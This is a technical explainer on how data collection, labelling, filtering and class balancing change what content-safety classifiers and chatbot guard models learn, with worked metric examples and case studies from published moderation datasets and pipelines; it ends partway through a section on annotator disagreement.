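# How data preprocessing changes what a safety classifier learns

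## What a safety classifier's score means and how preprocessing can change it

A safety classifier takes in a text, an image or another model's output and returns a score between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability that the item is harmful. Builders train it on examples that annotators or other models have labelled harmful or safe. Data preprocessing is what the builders do to those examples before training. They choose what to collect, decide whose labels to keep, remove items, fill gaps and set how many harmful examples to include. These steps don't change the model's design, but each can change which items the classifier flags or how reliable its scores are as probabilities.

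### Where the scores go

Online platforms run safety classifiers on posts, comments, videos and advertisements. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission.

A second use is as a guard model, a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs and is usually a language model itself. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which detects unsafe user requests, from response moderation, which detects replies that are unsafe given the request. Most guards read the conversation and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. What happens after a flag depends on the product. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that screen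 for dangerous biology requests to the company's Fable 5 model. When one flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model.

Reward models also score responses, but developers use those scores to train a language model to produce responses that score well. A reward model usually learns from comparisons in which a person or an AI system picks the better of two responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, which teaches the model to give the preferred response the higher reward. Adding 5 to every reward would not change the differences, so a single reward has no absolute meaning.

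Some reward models are designed to give a score with a fixed meaning. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) train one that gives both a safety label and a value between 0 and 1. They argue that ordinary safety classifiers make poor rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so a language model trained on them gets little graded feedback.

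A filter uses a threshold to turn the score into an action. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is 0.43 or more. It sends a remaining prompt to review if no class has a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest. An alternative setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35, for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts and will accept more false alarms.

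### The metrics, on ten messages

Suppose a classifier has scored ten messages, four of them harmful.

| Message | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| True label | harmful | harmful | safe | harmful | safe | safe | safe | harmful | safe | safe |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags messages A to E. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that it flags, two of six, or 33%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, three of five, or 60%. A threshold of 0.15 would also flag the harmful message H, raising recall to 100%, but it would flag the safe messages F and G too, lowering precision to 50%.

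The decision boundary divides all possible messages into those the classifier would flag and those it would let through. Changing the threshold or retraining on different data moves the boundary, and retraining can move it for some kinds of messages but not others.

Two common metrics don't require a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe one. In the table, the harmful message scores higher in 19 of the 24 possible pairs of a harmful and a safe message, so AUROC is 0.79. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

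Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each harmful message, going down the list. Here those values are 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B, 3/4 at D and 4/8 at H, so the average precision is 0.81. This is close to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which *Resolving power* (2023) interprets as average precision over all levels of recall.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful, so that about 20% of the items it scores at 0.2 are harmful. Expected calibration error sorts items into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and its share of harmful items. For example, ten messages might be split into two bins at a score of 0.5. The upper five have a mean score of 0.79 and 60% are harmful, a gap of 0.19. The lower five have a mean score of 0.21 and 20% are harmful, a gap of 0.01. The expected calibration error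 is the average, 0.10. Lek and colleagues use a variant that compares a guard's confidence in its verdict, harmful or safe, with how often the verdict is right. Jiang and colleagues define calibration for a reward model by the share of good responses instead of harmful ones, so among responses scored *s*, a share *s* should be good.

### What the base rate does to precision

If we replace each safe message in the table with ten copies of itself, the four harmful messages are now among 60 safe ones, and the base rate (the share of items that are harmful) drops from 40% to about 6%. The classifier and its scores stay the same, as do recall (75%), the false-positive rate (33%) and AUROC (0.79). Precision falls from 60% to 13%, because the three correct flags now come with twenty false ones, and average precision falls from 0.81 to 0.58.

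The general relation follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are safe but flagged. Suppose a classifier that most people would call very good, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, classifies a million items.

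| Base rate | Harmful items flagged | Safe items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | about 99% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.03% | 270 | 9,997 | 2.6% |

The bottom row is realistic for some kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports rates of 0.04% and 0.017% for two categories in prompts to OpenAI's models.

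Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show how good a classifier would have to be. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which is 90 in the example, must be at least (1 − base rate) / base rate. That minimum is 99 at a base rate of 1% and roughly 3,300 at 0.03%. At the 0.03% base rate, with recall held at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.027%. Pollanen studies tools that predict violent re-arrest, but the arithmetic is the same for any classifier that flags rare things.

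AUROC gives no hint of any of this, and many machine-learning authors therefore recommend AUPRC when the harmful class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, think the recommendation is wrong. They write the two metrics in parallel form. Set the threshold at the score of each harmful item in turn, and record the false-positive rate each time:

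AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all items flagged)

AUPRC depends on the base rate directly, as a multiplier, and also through the share of items flagged. That share is small when the score threshold is high, so AUPRC gives extra weight to mistakes among high-scoring items, while AUROC weights all mistakes equally. Which weighting is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, not only on how rare harmful items are. When missing a harmful item is far worse than a false alarm, as it is for many safety classifiers, McDermott and colleagues argue that a metric should favour fixing mistakes among low-scoring items, which is the opposite of what AUPRC does.

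Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also defend AUROC in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They don't consider it misleading as a measure of ranking, but they add that no AUROC value can show that a model is useful.

### Three things that preprocessing can change

A preprocessing step can change how a classifier ranks items, the probability it assigns to each rank, and the content features it uses to determine either. A change is *silent* when the metrics that builders usually report do not show it, so whether a change is silent depends on the field's reporting habits as well as on the classifier.

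Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most misleading metric when violations are rare. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, point out that at a base rate of 1% a model that flags nothing is 99% accurate. High accuracy also appears alongside much lower recall in the platforms' own DSA reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common template. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 for its automated moderation and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for user content and a recall of 0.0015. If YouTube computed recall in the ordinary way, its system caught about one violating item in 670. A preprocessing step could substantially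 reduce either system's recall while barely changing its accuracy.

Counts of removals don't show how accurate a classifier is either. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. More violations, better detection or over-blocking could each explain the increase. Successful appeals also more than doubled, which suggests at least some over-blocking, but many people never appeal. To tell the explanations apart, people have to judge a sample of posts, because precision and recall can only be calculated against true labels.

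Evaluations of guard models usually report better metrics. Lek and colleagues mainly use AUPRC and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at a threshold of 0.5. These metrics often show a change in ranking, but only its net effect. Suppose that after some cleaning of the training data, harmful message H rises above safe message G, while harmful message D drops below safe message E. The classifier now ranks two harmful messages differently, but AUROC is still 0.79 because one pair is now in the right order and another is now in the wrong order. Average precision falls from 0.81 to 0.79, a difference few people would investigate. If D represents a kind of harm that is rare in the test set, even a large loss on that kind of harm can barely change the average.

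Changes in probability are easier to miss. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC and AUPRC unchanged. In their example, an ovarian cancer model changed this way would recommend against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk. If the scores of the ten messages were divided by 100, A would score 0.0095, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. The expected calibration error would rise from 0.10 to about 0.40. F1 at a fixed threshold would reveal the change, but not if the builders picked a new threshold on the same test data, as they reasonably might. No preprocessing step divides scores by 100, but changing the ratio of harmful to safe examples shifts them all in one direction, by a roughly constant amount on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*).

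The features a classifier relies on can change without changing any number in the table. Suppose that A, B and D all contain the word "kill" and that H, the harmful message with a low score, does not. One classifier might have reached these scores by assessing what each message threatens, and another largely by reacting to the word. Nobody could tell them apart on these ten messages, but their scores would differ on a question such as how to kill a mosquito. Lek and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which a shortcut can satisfy as long as it separates the two classes in the training data. Preprocessing determines which shortcuts are available. Markov and colleagues warn that a model trained on imbalanced data can learn to treat anything of the form "X is hateful" as hateful. A test set drawn from the same pool contains the same pattern, so the shortcut works there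 too, and recall, precision, AUROC and calibration can all look good until the classifier is used on different traffic.

### The steps in working order

Builders differ in what they do and in what they call it, but the usual order is this:

1. Builders write a policy that defines what counts as harmful, including the borderline cases.
2. They choose which content to collect, from live traffic, public datasets or both.
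3. Annotators or other models label that content according to the policy.
4. Builders remove examples that look disputed, mislabelled, duplicated or too rare to be worth keeping.
5. They fill in missing values, labels or context with a guess, which statisticians call imputation.
6. They change the ratio of harmful to safe examples by dropping safe ones or repeating harmful ones, or get a similar effect by making errors on one class count more in training.
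7. They add synthetic harmful examples where real ones are scarce.
8. For a reward model, they arrange responses into pairs, one preferred and one rejected.
9. After training, they may recalibrate the scores, and they set the threshold.

The last step is not preprocessing in the strict sense, but it is where builders can repair some of the earlier damage to probabilities.

Builders usually repeat these steps. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The company then rewrote the rules that define harmful content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, which moved the decision boundary so that many more harmless questions got through. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues used the latest version of their classifier to help choose which production data annotators would label next. In such a loop, an error from one round of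 cleaning can affect which examples the next round collects.

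## Choosing which content to collect and label

Most of what people post online or ask a chatbot is safe, so a random sample contains very little harmful content. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) cites estimates that 0.1% to 3% of randomly collected tweets are abusive, and that the rate across platforms ranges from 0.001% to 8%. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found that 0.03% of items were hateful threats. At that rate, annotators would have to label more than three million items to find 1,000 examples.

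Rarity also makes the labels hard to check. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility to AI, three researchers labelled a random sample of posts as toxic or not. Toxic posts were so rare that the study reports only how often the labels matched, 97.7%, and omits the usual statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The match rate alone is weak evidence that the labels are right, because annotators who marked every post as safe without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

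Builders therefore look for harm where they expect to find it. Four methods are common:

- Keyword search collects only items that contain chosen words or hashtags, or that come from pages on chosen topics.
- Boosted random sampling starts with a random sample and adds items that are likely to be harmful, such as posts by users whom moderators have blocked.
- Score-based selection runs an existing classifier over the traffic and takes items that score above some threshold.
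- Uncertainty sampling takes items that score near 0.5, where the existing classifier is least sure. It is a form of active learning, in which a model helps to choose its own next training examples.

Each method gives annotators more harmful items to label, but also changes which kinds of harmful and safe items the classifier learns from. A test set selected the same way won't show this change.

### Words and authors that stand in for abuse

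Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple text classifier on each of six public datasets and tested it on held-out parts of that dataset. The F1 in the table is the mean of the F1 scores for abusive posts and for all other posts, in percent.

| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Selection | Abusive posts that contain an abusive word | F1 |
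|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | various | 1,525 | 31.9% | boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | various | 3,438 | 14.3% | keyword or topic | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | keyword or topic | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | keyword or topic | 32.7% | 70.4 |

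Implicit abuse, such as a calmly stated stereotype, contains no abusive words and is harder to detect than explicit abuse. F1 therefore falls as the share of explicit abuse in a dataset falls, except on the Waseem data, where the classifier did much better than expected.

The Waseem dataset's creators searched Twitter for terms that tend to appear alongside abuse, and the search brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on sport. As a result, when Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in each dataset, the top ten for the Waseem data included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", whereas nearly all of the top ten for the Founta data were swear words and slurs.

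To see what the classifier had learned, Wiegand and colleagues ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged about 70% of them. People who checked the tweets found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were false alarms.

Deleting 25 such topic words from the Waseem data lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The search terms were clues to the label. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with non-abusive ones. These drops understate the problem because other misleading words remained.

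A classifier could also use authorship as a shortcut, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier that learned that one person's style and favourite subjects would seem to detect racism very well. Wiegand and colleagues mention two other research teams that got good results by adding author information to their classifiers, but both teams had tested only on this dataset.

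Testing on a different dataset removes most of these advantages. The classifier trained on the Waseem data had an F1 of only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets, though classifiers trained on the Kaggle and Founta data still reached about 85 on each other's posts. Some of the Waseem drop probably occurs because the datasets define abuse differently, and merging their labels into "abusive" and "not abusive" cannot remove those differences. The football test is better evidence of a shortcut because people judged those tweets directly.

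Keyword search also misses harmful posts that don't contain the keywords. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked three Twitter datasets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The Davidson dataset was built by searching for slurs and then adding posts by the users found, and only 22 of its 1,430 abusive posts (1.5%) contain no listed word. The Founta dataset was built by applying the same slur list to a random sample, and 2,292 of its 4,965 abusive posts (46%) contain no listed word. AbuseEval came from searches for milder phrases such as "you are" and "gun control", and 74% of its abusive posts contain no listed word.

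A classifier can't learn much about implicit abuse from 22 examples, but more examples did not solve the problem. Yin and Zubiaga fine-tuned the language model BERT on each of the three datasets, and every time it had a strong tendency to label any post without a keyword as harmless.

Searching for slurs had the advantage of also collecting many safe posts that contain them, such as posts where friends use a reclaimed slur. About 96% of the normal posts in the Davidson data contain a listed word, and the classifier trained on that data wrongly flagged such posts much less often than the other two classifiers did.

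### When the source matters more than the selection

The six datasets in Wiegand and colleagues' comparison come from different sites, with different annotators, so the method of selection is not the only thing that could explain their results. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, repeated the comparison within a single source, and did so for two sources: Wikipedia talk pages and the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each they drew samples of 20,000 labelled posts, either at random or by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Because the Wikipedia collection already contained extra posts by blocked users, a random draw from it amounts to boosted random sampling. They assumed the same of Civil Comments. These are the F1 scores for abusive posts alone:

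| Source | Boosted random sampling | Topic words |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Selecting posts by topic made abuse harder to detect in both sources, by 14 points in one and 5 in the other. Changing the source made a difference of 23 to 32 points. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. Changing the source also changes the labels, because the two collections use different definitions of an abusive post.

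Razo and Kübler describe the gap between the two strategies as about 1%, but the F1 scores in the table differ by more than that. Their figure is close to the difference in accuracy on Civil Comments, 92.8% against 91.7%, and accuracy changes little when a classifier gets better or worse at detecting a rare class. They also found that results depend on the choice of topic. When they selected only Civil Comments posts that mentioned Trump, F1 rose to 38.9, higher than with random sampling.

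The replication raises doubts about the measure of explicit abuse too. The word list that Wiegand and colleagues used matched 91% of the abusive posts in a Wikipedia sample, but also 77% of the non-abusive ones. A hand-checked list of 151 words matched 64% of the abusive posts and 15% of the non-abusive ones.

None of this undermines the football result. Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on posts from the same kind of sample as its training data, so their tests would not expose such a shortcut. They left tests across different kinds of sample to future work.

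The source of the data also determines what a classifier learns about safe content. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments by topic automatically, without using labels. Over half of the comments were about Wikipedia-specific matters, such as editing, citations and copyright, and few of these were toxic. A classifier trained only on comments about such topics flagged far too many ordinary tweets, apparently because it classified anything unlike a discussion of editing as toxic.

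Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then kept the full dataset except for the safe comments on those topics. On tweets from other datasets, the classifier now caught 67% of hateful posts instead of 62%, and 40% of racist posts instead of 35%. It also recognised 97% of normal tweets instead of 96%. Changing the ratio of toxic to safe examples usually improves accuracy on one class at the expense of the other, so the gains probably came from the change in topics. F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89, so builders who tested only on those comments would have seen no reason to make the change. The researchers recommend looking at the topics in a collection before paying anyone to label it.

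### OpenAI's three streams

Builders who already have a classifier can use it to find new examples. OpenAI's moderation system of 2022 is old now, but Markov and colleagues published both the procedure and a comparison with random sampling. They first drew a large random sample of production traffic and scored it with the latest version of the classifier. Three streams then selected items for annotators:

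1. a random stream, which kept part of the data similar to real traffic;
2. a high-score stream, which picked at random from items above a threshold in each category;
3. an uncertainty stream, which picked the items with scores closest to 0.5.

Finally, they combined the streams, grouped the items by metadata, and reweighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A group 100 times as large as another would therefore supply about ten times as many examples, which keeps the largest groups from crowding out the rest.

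| Label | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Any undesired label | 3.4% | about 40% |

In the experiment, Markov and colleagues started from 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 production items in each of three rounds. At the rates in the table, a batch of 2,000 contains about 13 hateful threats with active learning and most likely one or none with random sampling. Average precision improved more with active learning in every category.

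They measured this on about 5,500 items of production traffic, which is a fairer test than using items the classifier helped to choose. The test may be imprecise for the rarest categories, because a random sample of that size would include only one or two hateful threats.

Active learning didn't prevent Markov and colleagues' classifier from learning shortcuts. It sometimes rated the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase, from a public test suite for hate speech, and 17 of them were undesired. The classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing a "#". Markov and colleagues think this happened because many of their hateful examples came from academic datasets of short tweets, so the "#" indicated an example's source and, indirectly, its label.

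The team found the first kind of problem by deleting words from training examples, one at a time, for as long as the score stayed above 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of what remained was unsafe, and the other 3% included stray symbols and apparently memorised passages. People who tried to break the classifier found the problem with "#". To fix these faults, the team changed the mix of sources and added synthetic examples.

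### Harm that the older model misses

Selection by score, like keyword search, can only find harm that resembles what builders already know about. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 harmful items, 500 overt and 500 implied, and an older classifier gives a high score to 90% of the overt items and 10% of the implied ones. Builders who label only high-scoring items will find 450 overt items and 50 implied ones, so implied harm will make up a tenth of their harmful examples instead of half. A new classifier that catches all overt harm and no implied harm would have 90% recall on a test set selected the same way, but 50% on real traffic.

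*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes this kind of selection for Google's image classifier. The developers took a random sample from about ten billion web images, ran a text classifier on the captions, and kept an image if its caption scored above 0.1 in at least one category of harm. They then picked 120,000 of these images at random for training. The low threshold lets in many doubtful cases, but the filter would still drop a photograph of extreme violence captioned "Saturday evening", because it scores only the caption. The filter also selects among the safe images, and those it keeps mostly have captions that hint at something risky.

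Language models now do this kind of filtering too. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in conversations, used a language model to select comments that were likely to be toxic, on the assumption that this would keep most toxicity, including the implicit kind. The human-labelled test set comes from the same preselected comments, so it can't be used to check that assumption.

Uncertainty sampling selects more lower-scoring items, but it misses harmful ones that the older classifier confidently calls safe. For the text guard described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google had about 134,000 examples, mostly synthetic, and wanted to label 15,000. An earlier model estimated each example's probability of violating a policy, and Google favoured examples with estimates closest to 0.5. It also kept 10% of the examples the model was confident about, in case the model was wrong. To avoid labelling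 many near-copies, Google grouped the examples by similarity and drew from each group in turn.

The benefit of uncertainty sampling seems to vary. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review, cites a 2012 result in which active learning reached 90% accuracy with about a third fewer labels than random sampling on some datasets. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a much smaller gain. It used a guard model to judge each training prompt four times and treated prompts with two or three correct verdicts as difficult. Adding extra copies of these prompts improved performance by 0.5%. The selection rule was meant to separate difficult prompts from mislabelled ones, but it also excludes prompts that the guard gets wrong every time, and some of those may be genuinely harmful prompts that it can't yet recognise.

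A harm that no one has trained a guard to detect may never reach the annotators. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Requests in a new category of harm often look like ordinary traffic and raise no alarm. The company has learned of these gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guard letting through requests for help with gambling. Ming and colleagues make a related criticism of another system, which uses a second classifier to look for gaps but never discovers the attacks that this classifier also misses.

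Selecting content by something other than a harm score is one partial remedy. Ming and colleagues look for groups of conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and people then decide whether each group represents a new harm. This method can find harm that scores low, but probably not harm that closely resembles safe training examples.

Another way to choose content is to look for cases where the classifier disagrees with a stronger model. The ShieldGemma 2 team generated images from prompts that the first ShieldGemma and a much larger model classified differently. Leaving these images out of training lowered F1 on Google's own benchmark from 93.7 to 91.3 for dangerous content and from 85.0 to 82.3 for violence, with no change for sexual content. The method doesn't find errors that both models make.

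Random sampling can find harm that an older model misses, but it is inefficient. If that harm makes up 0.05% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 items will contain about five examples. That is too few to train on, but it may be enough for builders to notice the problem.

### Where the safe examples come from

Safe examples are easy to find, so builders may label items that an older model scored low as safe without reviewing them. If 0.03% of the low-scoring pool is harmful, 100,000 such items will include about 30 harmful ones with the wrong label, all of the kind that the older model misses. If the harmful examples come only from high-scoring items, the training data may include this kind of harm only with the label "safe", and the new classifier learns to repeat the older model's mistakes. This follows from how the data is selected, but measuring the size of the effect on a real classifier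 would require an experiment.

Easy safe examples also make test results look better, even when the classifier hasn't changed. The ten messages in the previous section gave an AUROC of 0.79. If we add six safe messages that all score 0.01, each ranks below all four harmful messages, so AUROC rises to 0.90 and the false-positive rate falls from 33% to 17%.

One way to avoid this is to sample from every part of the score range. *Combating Toxic Language* describes a 2020 study that divided comments with toxicity scores below 0.5 into bands 0.1 wide and sampled from each. This gives annotators a mix of obviously safe and nearly toxic comments, including some low-scoring ones that may be harmful.

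Taking safe and harmful examples from different datasets creates another shortcut. The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026), part of a defence against harmful prompts, learned from 6,000 safe examples from two general collections of instructions and conversations, and 4,950 harmful ones from a separate collection of harmful queries. Any difference in length, style or formatting between the collections therefore also separates safe examples from harmful ones. The same kind of difference probably taught OpenAI's classifier to react to "#".

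Many builders of recent guards choose safe examples that resemble the harmful ones. For a new category of harm, Ming and colleagues draw all their safe examples from the same topic, such as advice on avoiding gambling losses when the harmful examples are requests for help with gambling. They argue that if the safe examples were unrelated, the guard could tell them from the harmful ones by topic alone, without judging intent.

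But a guard also has to recognise ordinary traffic as safe, and near-misses alone may not teach it that. For each type of risk, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers guards for AI agents, starts with safe examples that share surface features with the harmful ones. It splits the remaining places evenly between examples of other risks and general safe content, with a cap on each. *Shieldstral* (2026) reuses harmful content by changing the question. A violent message, for instance, becomes a negative example when the question is whether it contains some other kind of harm. This teaches the guard to tell harms apart. The training data also includes truly safe content, which the guard needs in order to learn what harmless content looks like.

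### What to record

Builders can correct for uneven selection later if they know how likely each item was to be selected. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, do this every day at Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. In production, they give each item a weight:

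weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The constant gives even items with very low scores a chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone for the same number of labels.

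To undo the uneven selection, they divide each labelled item's contribution by its probability of selection. A simpler case shows how this works. Suppose that a platform has a million items and an older model gives 10,000 of them a high score. Builders label 1,000 of these and find 300 harmful. They also label 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find 2 harmful. Each high-scoring item in the sample stands for 10 items on the platform, and each low-scoring one stands for 990:

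estimated harmful items = 300 × 10 + 2 × 990 = 4,980

The base rate is therefore about 0.5%, although 15% of the labelled items are harmful. By the same calculation, the older model gave high scores to only about 60% of the harmful content. The estimate is rough because two items account for 40% of the estimated harmful content. Weighting could not have revealed the harmful content that the older model missed if builders had labelled no low-scoring items.

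Relying too heavily on the risk score makes such estimates less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers. Using the unmodified score narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. Using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average but became less precise.

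Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement. Builders of a classifier could use the same weights to estimate its precision and recall on real traffic from an uneven test sample. They could also use the weights in training, but this is riskier because an item that counts 990 times can dominate what the classifier learns.

Each item's source and author are also worth recording. Counting harmful and safe examples by source would reveal a dataset like SafeThinker's, where the label can be inferred from the source. Counting by author would have shown that one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets in the Waseem data. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author, and builders can also keep all of each author's posts in either the training set or the test set. Both steps require only an anonymous code for each author.

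Dobi and colleagues also store the versions of the policy, prompt and model behind each label. If items are selected by a model's scores, builders need to store that model's version too, because different versions miss different items. A keyword search gives most items no chance of selection, so there are no useful selection probabilities to store. Builders can instead record which query found each item and check whether the query's words appear mainly in harmful examples. If they do, Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding random posts that contain those words, most of which will be safe.

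## Removing disputed, mislabelled, duplicate and rare examples

After annotators label a dataset, builders usually delete items that annotators disagreed about, items whose labels look wrong, repeated items, and categories with too few examples to be useful. These filters remove real faults, but they can also remove a larger share of harmful examples than of safe ones, and a larger share of unusual harmful examples than of typical ones. If builders clean the test set in the same way, their metrics no longer measure performance on the kinds of content they deleted.

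### Split votes

Suppose that 30% of annotators would call a certain kind of joke harmful, and that three annotators, chosen at random, label each such joke. All three call it harmful with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%. A majority vote therefore labels 21.6% of these jokes harmful.

Builders who keep only unanimous items keep the 2.7% with three harmful votes and the 34.3% with three safe votes, or 37% altogether. Of the jokes that remain, only 7.3% have the label "harmful". The same calculation for other kinds of content gives:

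| Annotators who would call it harmful | Majority vote says harmful | Unanimous items | Share of unanimous items labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 73% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 37% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 37% | 92.7% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 73% | 99.9% |

Taking a majority vote and keeping only unanimous examples both push the share of examples labelled harmful towards 0% or 100%, and adding annotators makes this worse. With five annotators, a majority vote labels 16% of the jokes harmful. If only the jokes that all five agree on are kept, 1.4% of those are labelled harmful.

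A soft label instead records the share of votes, such as 0.67 for two harmful votes out of three. A classifier that learned its labels perfectly would score the jokes at 0.30 with soft labels, 0.22 with majority labels and 0.07 with unanimous ones. The order of the rows is the same in each case, so AUROC would not reveal the difference, and neither would calibration if the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels. But a threshold of 0.25 would flag the jokes only with soft labels.

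Real disputes also affect one class more than the other. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five votes on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter:

| Agreement | Not offensive | Offensive | Offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 3,669 | 866 | 19% |
| Four of five | 2,043 | 1,113 | 35% |
| Three of five | 1,673 | 1,389 | 45% |
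| All tweets | 7,385 | 3,368 | 31% |

Keeping only the tweets whose annotators all agreed would retain half of the inoffensive tweets but only a quarter of the offensive ones. The researchers had deliberately picked many tweets that their classifiers disagreed about, so an ordinary sample would probably lose fewer. They also planted test tweets in each batch and discarded the work of annotators who failed them, so carelessness doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The most disputed tweets included rhetorical questions, anger at nobody in particular, and remarks that made sense only with the earlier conversation. A training set of unanimous tweets would contain few examples of these kinds.

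Dropping the tweets with the closest votes from the training data still seems reasonable if the aim is to match majority labels. Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT on sets of 900 tweets, each half offensive so that the class ratio could not affect the comparison. The model scored 0.746 out of 1 when trained on unanimously labelled tweets and 0.639 when trained on tweets with three-to-two votes. Combining these two sets gave 0.723, lower than the unanimous tweets alone. The best mixture, at 0.755, combined the unanimous and four-to-one tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues argue that disputed tweets still carry some signal and that test sets in particular should include more of them.

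The order of the steps matters too. In HateXplain, a public dataset, three annotators label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found disagreement on about half of the posts. In the test portion, 405 of the 950 disputes were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive. If a builder wants a classifier that treats both as harmful, those disputes don't matter, but a filter applied too early still deletes the posts:

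| Procedure | Harmful posts kept | Normal posts kept | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,142 | 782 | 59% |
| Keep unanimous posts, then merge the two harmful labels | 470 | 504 | 48% |
| Merge the two harmful labels, then keep unanimous posts | 875 | 504 | 63% |

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three BERT classifiers on HateXplain. The first used majority labels, the second used soft labels, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

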